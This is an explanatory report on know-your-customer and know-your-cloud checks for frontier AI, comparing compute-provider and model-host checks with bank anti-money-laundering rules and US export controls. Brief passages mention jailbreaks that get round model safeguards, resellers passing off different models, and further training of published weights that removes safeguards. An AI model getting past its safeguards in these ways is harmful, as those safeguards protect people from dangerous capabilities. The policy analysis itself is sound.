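# Know-your-customer and know-your-cloud rules for frontier AI

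## Who checks whom

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to check who a customer is, how risky the dealing is, and whether the customer's later behaviour matches what the business learned. Banks have long had such duties, and researchers, companies and the US government have extended the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). In AI, the customer may be a person using a finished model, a firm that wants to train a new one, or a data centre buying chips. Know-your-cloud rules instead require a customer to check its supplier, so the firm that made a model must examine the data centres it entrusts with that model.

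The rules concern frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, warned that such models might carry out automated cyberattacks or help non-experts design biological weapons. A bank usually has a contract with the person who moves the money, but in AI several firms can stand between the seller of a chip and the user of a chatbot, and each may know only the parties it deals with directly.

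### The parties

The chain begins with the chip seller, which supplies processors built for AI work. A data-centre operator runs those chips in a building with enough power and cooling. A compute provider rents out the computing power, or "compute". It is often the same firm as the operator, as with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it need not own a data centre. A reseller rents compute in bulk and sells it on in smaller pieces. The model developer uses the compute to train a model. Other firms then build products on that model, such as a tool for lawyers or an assistant for laboratory staff. Resellers also operate at this stage, buying access to finished models and selling it on. The end user is last in the chain.

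A single data centre can involve several parties. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that one firm may own the building, another guard it, another own the computing hardware, another handle digital security, and yet another use the compute. The US export rule it describes, from January 2025 and since rescinded, took account of this. Saying that "the data centre" is responsible for a check therefore doesn't make clear which party is responsible.

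A developer and its cloud provider can also be close partners or the same company. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that some AI firms manage their own data centres and others have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud companies. A developer that runs its own chips has no outside supplier to question it. Heim and colleagues would treat in-house supply like any other compute provision, so a large technology company could not avoid oversight by calling its use internal.

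### Training a model and running it

In training, computers adjust a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Training a frontier model takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips, which had to be close together with the methods of 2024. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has it and suitable chips can give the model inputs and get outputs, which is called running the model, or inference. Running a model once takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train it, but a service with millions of users also needs a great many chips.

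A training run is usually measured by its total FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports an export-control performance rating for Nvidia's H100 chip that implies a maximum of about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If 10,000 of these chips ran at an assumed 40 percent of that peak, they would do about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and reach 10<sup>25</sup> in about 29 days, using about seven million chip-hours. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so a provider can estimate a customer's FLOP from its own invoices.

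Most customers who rent compute for training use infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which gives them raw computing power over a network to run their own software. Customers can also rent access to a finished, hosted model, in which case they send inputs to a machine the host controls and never hold the weights. If a model is open-weight, the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download them.

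These differences determine how long a check stays useful. A host can close a user's account, and a compute provider can cut off a renter in the middle of a job, but nobody can recall a published file. Egan and Heim similarly argue that a government cannot take back a chip or control its use after export, whereas a cloud customer has computing power only for as long as the provider allows it.

### Three duties

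The phrase "KYC for AI" covers checks on different people for different purposes. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes two kinds: cloud companies could check the developers who rent from them, and AI companies could check the users of their models. Microsoft proposed a third kind, called know your cloud, in 2023.

The developer of a model, or the firm that hosts it, is responsible for the *user check*, which aims to prevent misuse of the finished model. BlueDot Impact gives the example of a model that finds security holes. A genuine security firm may use it to help a bank repair its systems, while an unknown entity in North Korea should not get the same access. The check works only if the host can see and refuse requests, so it cannot stop someone who runs stolen or published weights on their own machines. It must also handle a large volume of requests. *Beyond Training*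 (Ansari, 2026) contrasts the few large, identifiable customers who book long training jobs with the many small requests, often written by software, that a model in use receives.

Checks on users also depend on the host being honest. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting models in use, and judged that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial products. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate when the organization serving the model was a highly capable state-level adversary. These ratings are one author's judgements, though a second rater re-scored seven of the mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two.

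*Know your cloud* rules require developers to deploy their models only with data-centre operators that meet set requirements, to prevent theft of the weights and insecure hosting. The check provides little information about the people who use the model, since a secure data centre will still process harmful requests. It is also weak against malicious developers, who have no reason to look for a strict host.

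A *compute-customer check* is the responsibility of the firm that rents out chips and, in some versions, of the firm that sold them. It is meant to reveal unreported training or training by legally barred customers. Egan and Heim propose that providers identify large customers and their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company), ask what the compute is for, and monitor whether usage matches the answer.

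Egan and Heim were cautious about whether a compute provider could tell training a model from running one at large scale, because both need a great deal of compute and a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Heim and colleagues, writing in 2024, thought that providers could probably tell the two apart from billing records and basic technical data, and could measure the compute used. In both papers, the provider cannot see the customer's code or data. A provider could therefore know that a customer had trained a very large model, but not what data went into it or whether the customer had tested it for dangerous abilities. Checks that apply only at frontier scale also miss small models, some of which, Egan and Heim note, already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons.

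### One company through the chain

A hypothetical start-up called Fenwright has money and a research team but no chips. It needs 10,000 chips for a month and gets them from a reseller. The reseller holds a block of capacity from a compute provider, and the provider rents space from a data-centre operator outside the United States.

The compute-customer check should happen at this point and establish who owns Fenwright, where its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters, and what it plans to train. But the provider's contract is with the reseller. The provider may vet the reseller thoroughly and leave the reseller to vet its own customers. The reseller, a small firm, may assume that such a large provider screens everything that runs on its machines. Both positions are reasonable, but together they leave Fenwright unchecked. Egan and Heim's list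 of possible requirements includes having the provider investigate, where relevant, anyone to whom its customer sublets the compute. The chip seller is even further removed from Fenwright, since it knows which firm bought the chips but may know nothing about who rents them.

Suppose Fenwright said it wanted the chips to serve a chatbot to the public, but then started training a model. The provider can see how many chips work together, how they are networked and how long they run, and this pattern may look like training. Egan and Heim list a mismatch between stated purpose and actual use among the warning signs they propose to monitor. But the person reading the usage data can spot the mismatch only if they also have the customer's statement, which the reseller may have kept in its own files.

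After a month, Fenwright has its model weights and copies them to two clouds. Cloud A is one of the largest providers. Cloud B is cheaper and leases its data halls, with guards, from another company. Under know-your-cloud rules, Fenwright now has to check both, because a thief needs only one copy and will go for the weaker site. Fenwright might read Cloud B's security documents and assume that they also cover the landlord's staff. Cloud B might assume that Fenwright has encrypted the weights and protects its own passwords. Heim and colleagues stress that a provider's protections can fail if the AI company neglects its own, so inspecting the building is not enough.

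Fenwright then sells access in two ways, through accounts on its own website and through Cloud A's catalogue of models. Fenwright is clearly responsible for checking the users with website accounts. Suppose that catalogue customers sign up with Cloud A and pay it directly. Fenwright may assume that Cloud A knows who they are, while Cloud A may know who pays the bill but leave Fenwright to judge whether anyone is misusing the model. A check requires knowing both who the customer is and how they use the model, and in this arrangement each firm could have only half of that information.

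One of Fenwright's customers, a software firm, builds an assistant for laboratories and signs up thousands of users. Fenwright sees them as a single busy account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety framework that lists KYC screening for users with high output needs. Such screening would flag the account and identify the software firm, but it would not identify the one laboratory user with a dangerous project unless the contract required the firm to check its users and pass on what it finds.

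Resellers of model access make it harder for customers to know which model they are using and for developers to know who their customers are. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites an audit of "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to supply an official model, in which 45.83 percent of model identity tests failed. The figure counts tests, not sellers, so it does not show how many resellers cheat. But a customer who pays such a service for Fenwright's model may get a different one, while Fenwright never learns that the customer exists.

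All of this assumes that Fenwright keeps its weights private. If it publishes them, its user check covers only people who still choose to access the model through Fenwright, and cloud providers no longer have secret weights to guard. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it further, which according to Ansari removes the model's built-in safeguards, although controls on a hosting platform can persist. A compute provider may still notice a customer who runs the model on a very large scale, but it will not notice someone who runs it at home.

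### What was law in December 2026

Little of this was compulsory. Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law in mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). The binding duties in the United States came from export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates that, since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to export advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the company itself is located. A seller therefore has to know where its buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent are. A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues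 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), extends this check to those who rent compute from data centres abroad.

Both requirements depend on the customer's ties to particular countries. Neither includes a check on whether a training run is safe, so Fenwright could train what it liked if it had no such ties. According to National Law Review, the November rule also does not, by its terms, cover compute rented from a facility inside the United States. Heim and colleagues describe a 2023 executive order meant to make American providers identify their foreign customers, but the government has since revoked it.

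Companies still set their own practices for checking users. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* predicts growing calls for a broad legal mandate and argues that lawmakers should distrust such a mandate, with a possible exception for early access to the most advanced systems. The government could still intervene directly in who used a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* (2026) reports that export-control restrictions halted access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, and that the company restored access on 1 July.

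| Check | Who checks whom | US status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User check | Developer or host checks the model's users | Company practice; general mandates are proposals |
| Know your cloud | Developer checks data-centre operators | Proposal |
| Chip-buyer check | Chip seller checks the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent | Binding law |
| Compute-customer check, data centres abroad | Chip seller and data-centre operator check renters for ties to arms-embargoed countries or Macau | Binding law |
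| Compute-customer check, data centres in the United States | Compute provider checks all large renters | Proposal |

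## How banks check customers, and how well it works

In the United States, banks' duty to check customers comes mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress strengthened after the attacks of September 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, writes many of the detailed rules and receives the banks' reports of suspicious activity.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard, which countries adapt to their own legal systems. It last amended its Recommendations (FATF, 2012) in June 2026. Recommendation 10, on customer due diligence, rules out anonymous accounts and calls for a check when a customer first deals with the bank, when a one-off transaction exceeds 15,000 dollars or euros, and when the bank suspects a crime or doubts information it already holds.

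### The procedure, step by step

A bank first collects a customer's name, address, identifying number and, for a person, date of birth. It then checks these details against a passport or an independent database. Banks also need procedures for customers they can't verify. Willkie (2026) describes a proposed rule that would require such procedures from issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value. An issuer would have to specify when to refuse an account, when to limit or close it, and when to report the customer if it could not form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) traces the proposal to a statute that treats these issuers as financial institutions. Congress could impose similar duties on compute providers by passing a statute that treats them the same way.

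When a customer is a company, a US bank must identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of it, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

Suppose Fenwright, the hypothetical AI start-up, opens a business account. Its founder owns 20 percent of the shares directly. She also owns 40 percent of a holding company that owns 25 percent of Fenwright, which gives her a further 10 percent (0.40 × 0.25). Her total is 30 percent, so the bank must identify her. If five unrelated people each owned 20 percent instead, none would meet the ownership test, and the bank would have to identify only the person in charge. A start-up that has sold shares to many investors can easily have no owner who meets the test.

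The bank must verify that these people are who they claim to be, but it does not have to prove that they own the company. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* explains that a bank may rely on the customer's own account of its ownership unless it knows of facts that reasonably call it into question. A person with a genuine passport can therefore pose as the owner on someone else's behalf.

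Next, the bank asks what the account is for and rates the risk, normally by considering the customer's business, the countries involved, the services it wants and the expected size of its payments. Fenwright, for example, might expect large payments from investors and regular payments to staff and cloud companies. This work and the later monitoring form part of customer due diligence, sometimes known as the "fifth pillar" of a bank's programme, according to the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). The other pillars are internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing.

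Banks check riskier customers more closely. For a foreign head of government, for example, FATF's standard calls for senior management to approve the relationship and for the bank to establish where the customer's wealth came from. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed writing this approach into its programme rules. Under the proposal, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, banks would direct more staff and attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones.

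Once the account is open, the bank compares actual transactions with what it expected. Software usually raises an alert first, and an analyst then looks for an innocent explanation. In structuring, a familiar warning sign, a customer splits a large cash deposit to stay under the reporting threshold, which has long been $10,000 in the United States. If Fenwright began receiving daily cash deposits of $9,500, an analyst would have good reason to ask why a software company handled so much cash.

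If the explanation doesn't resolve the bank's suspicion, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. Under the long-standing US rule, a bank generally reports suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more within 30 days of detecting them, or within 60 days if it has no suspect. It must not tell the customer about the report, because a warned customer could move the money or destroy evidence. US law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report. FATF's standard and the US rules both generally require banks to keep records for at least five years, so investigators can reconstruct events after the account has closed.

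### US ownership rules in late 2026

Banks in the United States must collect ownership information from their customers. The Corporate Transparency Act also required companies to send this information to a federal database, but the government has since largely dismantled the database.

Cherry Bekaert's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Small Businesses* reports that a final rule of 11 August 2026 permanently ended beneficial ownership reporting for US companies and US persons. FinCEN will delete the data it holds on people it reasonably believes to be US persons. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they report only their foreign owners. Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) says that a foreign owner may be able to avoid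 reporting by forming a US company. If that company then opened a bank account or rented chips, neither the bank nor the compute provider could check its owners against a federal register.

FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners*, an order of 13 February 2026, also lets banks skip their own ownership check when an existing business customer opens another account. Banks must still check when the customer opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when their own risk procedures require it. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, reports that FinCEN considers the change unlikely to weaken the risk-based system.

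On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed making this relief permanent, but the proposal was not yet in force in December. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments and confirms that the 2016 rule, as modified by the February order, still applies. The proposal would keep the 25 percent test and let banks take ownership data from third parties, though the customer would still have to certify it. The FDIC (2026), which insures deposits and supervises banks, welcomed the plan as a way to focus banks on the greatest threats.

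The proposal would also expressly allow banks to ask about an owner's immigration status and right to work if other risk indicators justified it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) connects this to an executive order issued in May and warns that later administrations or state authorities may examine why a bank asked and whether it passed the answers to immigration enforcement. Designers of a similar scheme for AI should expect governments to find new uses for customer files, and should decide early who may see them.

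### Relying on another bank's checks

A small foreign bank that needs to make payments in dollars usually opens an account with a large bank in the United States. The large bank is called the correspondent and the small one the respondent. The payments come from the respondent's customers, whom the correspondent has never met. Some respondents also let other banks send payments through their accounts, a practice bankers call nesting, which puts the original customer another step away from the correspondent.

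Under FATF's Recommendation 13, a bank that provides an account to another bank (the correspondent) must examine the other bank's (the respondent's) business, reputation, supervision and controls, and establish which bank is responsible for what. Senior management must approve each new relationship. If the respondent's customers can use the account directly, the correspondent must be satisfied that the respondent has checked them and can supply the information on request. Neither bank may deal with a shell bank, which has no physical presence where it is registered and no supervised parent group. FATF's 2016 guidance on correspondent banking clarified that the correspondent need not check every customer of the respondent, though it should monitor the payments and ask about unusual ones.

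This arrangement depends on the respondent telling the truth. In December 2022 Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, pleaded guilty in the United States to defrauding its American correspondents. According to the US Justice Department, its Estonian branch had moved about $160 billion through US banks for customers who lived outside Estonia, and Danske had misled those banks when they asked about the branch's controls.

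Governments can respond by cutting a foreign bank off from their own banks. FinCEN has proposed to bar US institutions from keeping correspondent accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. According to a summary by RegAlert, which republishes Federal Register notices, FinCEN alleges that MBaer had inadequate controls and helped launder money linked to Venezuelan corruption and to illicit Russian and Iranian activity. A bank that loses these accounts may be unable to make dollar payments, so even foreign banks that the US doesn't supervise have a strong reason to satisfy US authorities.

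A cloud provider that sells to a reseller is in much the same position as a correspondent bank. It could examine the reseller's procedures, require it to hand over a customer's details on request, and cut off the reseller entirely if it refused. But a correspondent bank can also compare names with sanctions lists, because FATF's Recommendation 16 requires information about the payer and the recipient to travel with a cross-border payment. A cloud provider gets no equivalent information when a reseller rents chips to a customer.

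### Evidence on effectiveness

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran the best-known field test of identity checks on companies, described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted to form a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. They varied the emails at random, so that some appeared to come from low-risk customers and others suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

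In the experiment, reported in 2012, 48 percent of the replies failed to ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in wealthy countries such as the United States. Telling firms about the international rules did not make them more likely to comply, and firms asked for certified documents less often when offered extra money to break the rules.

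Random assignment makes these comparisons persuasive, but the researchers stopped before forming the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The experiment tested company-formation firms, not banks, but its results are relevant to banks because they must identify the owners of the companies these firms create. If the formation paperwork was false or empty, a bank that relies on the customer's certification has little to check that certification against.

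Ronald Pol tried to judge the whole system in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). He combined published estimates of criminal proceeds, money recovered and compliance spending, and concluded that the policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and costs businesses over a hundred times what authorities recover. His figures, rounded, are $3 billion recovered out of $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, and $300 billion in compliance costs.

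Each of those totals is uncertain, especially the proceeds, because criminals hide their income. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday had already argued in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) that the available data could not support a sound evaluation of these policies. Pol's ratio also leaves out crimes that people never attempted because they could not safely bank the money. But even if true proceeds were only a tenth of the estimate, authorities would still recover only about 1 percent.

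Pol's ratio omits deterrence, but there is some evidence of it from Colombia, which tightened its banking controls in 2008. *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, by Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villavicencio and Tomas Williams, finds that deposits then fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking, which suggests that the rules kept some criminal money out of banks. Banks that had relied on those deposits lent less elsewhere, and small firms that borrowed from them suffered. The study doesn't show whether drug trafficking fell or traffickers moved their money by other means.

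Estimates of how often suspicious activity reports are used depend on what a researcher counts as use. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017, the 19 institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities in the EU investigated about 10 percent of reports further.

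These figures do not count investigators who search the database without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020. It estimated that more than 72 percent had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Those reports include routine filings on large cash transactions, and the survey measured how many investigators used reports, not how many reports proved useful. The two sets of findings are compatible. Most reports may never lead to an inquiry even though most investigators search the database, which is useful because it holds all the reports in one place.

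A bank's monitoring can also have large gaps that its written policy does not reveal. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. The Justice Department found that the bank's automated system had failed to monitor 92 percent of transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023, and one of them gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Prosecutors blamed pressure to keep the compliance budget flat while the bank's business and risks grew.

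One case is not enough to tell how common such failures are, but it suggests that a useful question for an auditor is what share of activity the monitoring system covers. Without knowing that share, an auditor can learn little from a count of alerts or reports. For a compute provider, it could be the share of chip-hours matched to a verified customer and a stated purpose.

The penalty came years after the failures began. Enforcement may become more centralised. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions* reports that FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would normally require federal bank supervisors to give FinCEN's director 30 days' notice before a major enforcement or supervisory action.

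### Customers whom banks drop

A bank can reduce its legal risk by refusing a whole category of customers instead of judging each one, a practice known as de-risking. It most often affects money-transfer firms, charities that work in war zones, and small foreign banks. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of banking authorities and 75 percent of large international banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80 percent of US banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for some types of customer that drew closer money-laundering oversight.

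The rules are not the only cause. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) identified profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions. The two causes are hard to separate because an expensive check can make a small account unprofitable. FATF has tried to limit the damage by revising its standards to promote financial inclusion. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower (FATF, 2025).

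Banks have also restricted customers for reasons that have little to do with money laundering. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) summarises an October 2026 government review of the nine largest national banks. Between 2020 and September 2025, all nine had policies that could affect customers' access to services because of their political or religious beliefs or lawful business. The review criticised broad reputational-risk policies that lacked clear, objective criteria. It doesn't measure de-risking under money-laundering rules, but a compute provider with vague powers to refuse "risky" customers could create the same problem. A university laboratory or foreign start-up might lose access because a large company was cheaper to check.

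### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Compute providers have an advantage over banks because they would have far fewer customers to check. FinCEN estimates that 14,554 financial institutions open about 5.46 million accounts a year for companies and other legal entities, according to *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026). If 100 customers a year rented enough compute to train a frontier model, and each check took 80 hours, the work would total 8,000 hours a year, or about four full-time employees. The same check on 5.46 million accounts would take more than 200,000 employees.

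Having fewer customers to check also reduces false alarms. Suppose a test catches 99 percent of criminals and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million bank customers with 100 criminals, it would produce 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Among 100 compute customers with one criminal, it would produce about one correct alert and one false one, and an analyst could investigate both thoroughly. The user check lacks this advantage because a popular model may have as many customers as a bank. BlueDot Impact also warns that the user check could expose very private information by tying verified identities to conversations, especially when people use a chatbot as a therapist.

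The 99 percent in that example is generous, because nobody has agreed on what suspicious compute use looks like. Banks have decades of prosecuted cases to learn from, and governments publish descriptions of common laundering methods. A dangerous training run may use the same number of chips, the same software and the same hours as a harmless one. Compute providers can look for a false identity or a mismatch between stated purpose and actual use, but they have few past cases to show which patterns precede harm. Egan and Heim propose that the government define the high-risk profiles that providers must report.

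Egan and Heim's proposal also needs someone to receive the reports. Banks send theirs to a financial intelligence unit, a national agency that collects and analyses them. In the United States, this is FinCEN. An AI provider can contact the police or a government department, but no agency yet has the job of combining reports from every provider. This makes it easy for a barred customer to try one provider after another. If each of five providers caught the customer 80 percent of the time, independently and without telling the others, the customer would still have a 67 percent chance of getting past at least one. Egan and Heim also ask for guidance on what competing providers may share under antitrust law.

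Banks' reporting deadlines would also be too long for AI training. A US bank normally has 30 days to file a report after it detects suspicious activity, while the 10,000-chip training run described earlier takes about 29 days. A late report can still help recover laundered money or convict the person who moved it, but a report on a training run could arrive after the customer had copied the finished weights to another country. A useful scheme for compute would need a much shorter deadline and someone with authority to pause a running job.

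A single miss may also do far more harm than in banking. Society tolerates a system that misses most laundered money because the harm is spread over many transactions, and catching more of them reduces it. If one missed customer could use a model to help make a biological weapon, a high average detection rate would not be very reassuring. That is a reason to spend more on each check, and also not to rely on customer checks alone, since banks and company-formation firms have so often failed at them.

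Know-your-cloud rules resemble the checks that banks make on their own suppliers. Hare and colleagues report that US regulators have proposed new guidance on those checks, under which a bank's effort would depend on how important the service is and how much harm a failure could cause. The guidance would not create enforceable standards.

| Element of the bank's duty | AI counterpart | Where the analogy fails |
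|---|---|---|
| Identify and verify the customer | Compute provider or model host verifies who opens the account | A reseller's account can conceal many renters or users |
| Find beneficial owners | Provider identifies a renter's owners and ultimate parent | The 25 percent test looks for people, while export controls depend on where the parent company is; widely held start-ups may have no owner above 25 percent |
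| Establish purpose and rate the risk | Provider asks what the customer will train; host asks how it will use the model | No agreed factors separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones |
| Apply closer checks to risky customers | Provider reviews very large training runs; host reviews access to hazardous abilities | A small specialised model can be dangerous |
| Monitor transactions | Provider monitors chip-hours; host monitors requests | A compute provider normally cannot see the customer's code or data |
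| Report suspicions confidentially | Provider or host reports to a government body | No AI equivalent of the financial intelligence unit exists, and a training run may end before anyone acts |
| Keep records | Provider keeps ownership and usage records; host keeps user records | Conversations can reveal more about a person than payments do |
| Check respondent banks | Provider checks its resellers | Payment messages name the payer and recipient, but rented compute does not identify its end user |
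| Check suppliers | Developer checks its data-centre operators (know your cloud) | A thief who copies the weights once can keep using them after the developer changes supplier |
| Refuse or close the account | Provider stops the job; host closes the account | Neither can recall weights that someone has already copied |

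## How AI developers check the users of their models

An AI developer that distrusts a customer can refuse or close the account, as a bank can, but it can also accept the customer and withhold some of the model's capabilities. The largest developers have built their user checks around this option. Most people still sign up for a chatbot with little more than an email address or phone number. But a user who wants help breaking into a computer system, such as a security firm hired to find weaknesses in a client's system, must first prove their identity and explain their purpose.

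BlueDot Impact suggests that developers verify customers' identities, ask about intended use, define what would count as suspicious for each customer, monitor inputs and outputs, and report suspicions to law enforcement. Developers also have to decide which model abilities require user checks and whether it matters who owns the customer.

### Choosing which abilities need a check

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards, including software that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Claude Mythos 5 had the safeguards lifted in some areas and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic did the same with version 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 became generally available while Mythos 5.1 stayed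 with vetted partners. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that these partners were certain US organizations.

This arrangement spares most users an identity check. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If 200 million of them each took five minutes to prove their identity, the checks would take almost 17 million hours of users' time. If 1 percent of the cases needed ten minutes of a reviewer's time, the reviews would occupy about 170 full-time staff for a year.

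Unverified users may lose little in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. These are the company's own figures, and an average across many sciences is weak evidence about virologists, who would probably meet the safeguards far more often.

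The check restricts access only to what the safeguards actually block. An unverified user who finds a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, gets some of what a verified user has. In the June statement, Anthropic doubted that any developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed instead to make them narrow or expensive, and to detect and stop successful ones quickly.

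Other developers have restricted access to whole models. In April 2025 Google offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental cybersecurity model, to selected organizations and professionals who applied. Google DeepMind gives academic researchers the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, on request. In February 2023 Meta approved researchers case by case for its first LLaMA language model and sent them the weights. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online. A developer that shares weights can lose control of them through a single recipient, even if it judged almost every applicant correctly.

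### Verifying the person or organization

In April 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began verifying organizations that use its API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that a customer needed a government ID from a supported country to use advanced models and extra functions.

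By late 2026 OpenAI could ask for two checks, one for businesses and one for individuals. A business provides its legal name, current address, information about its activities and, where requested, a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant is allowed to act for it, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and screen the business for risk. An individual needs an original, unexpired photo ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organization, which makes it harder to use one passport to open many accounts.

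Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, digital IDs and student cards, and also asks for a company's legal name, address and registration number when someone verifies on its behalf. Persona, a contractor, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can look at the records, such as during an appeal, but says that it does not copy the images to its own systems or use identity data to train models. A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum, in *Organization could not be verified*, says that Persona also runs OpenAI's ID check. If so, a breach at Persona could expose users of both companies.

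A user who fails a check is usually denied only the extra functions. OpenAI lets unsuccessful applicants keep their existing access, but its staff cannot override the result or explain it in detail. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a form for contacting its staff. Users who were not eligible for an account can lose it. Anthropic has listed use by under-18s and sign-up from an unsupported location among the reasons for banning accounts after verification.

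Verifying an organization does not show which person in it is using the model. Avivah Litan, an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025), called OpenAI's new check simpler than Microsoft's but pointed out that it verified the organization and not each user. OpenAI now lets administrators enable its more sensitive functions for particular staff or projects. The developer then has to trust the customer's administrators to decide who qualifies.

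### Establishing ownership

In September 2025 Anthropic began restricting access by ownership as well as location. It already refused service in some countries, including China, but companies from those countries had gained access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organizations that are subject to control from an unsupported region because of their ownership, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Anthropic argued that the law in these places could force a company to share data or work with intelligence services, whatever its managers wanted.

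Reviewers can apply the word "indirectly" in more than one way. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a customer in Germany. If a reviewer multiplies the shares, the Shenzhen company owns 36 percent of the customer, so the customer passes. If the reviewer follows control down the chain, the customer fails, because the Shenzhen company controls the holding company, which controls the customer. Anthropic's broader wording about control seems to cover this customer under either method. A developer writing such a rule should state the method, or two reviewers may decide the same case differently.

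Anthropic also has to find out who owns its business customers. Its published list for business verification includes a company's name, address and registration number, but no ownership chart. The registration number can be looked up in a public register, but many registers name the directors without naming the ultimate parent. Banks require business customers to certify who owns them, and a developer with an ownership rule could reasonably ask for the same.

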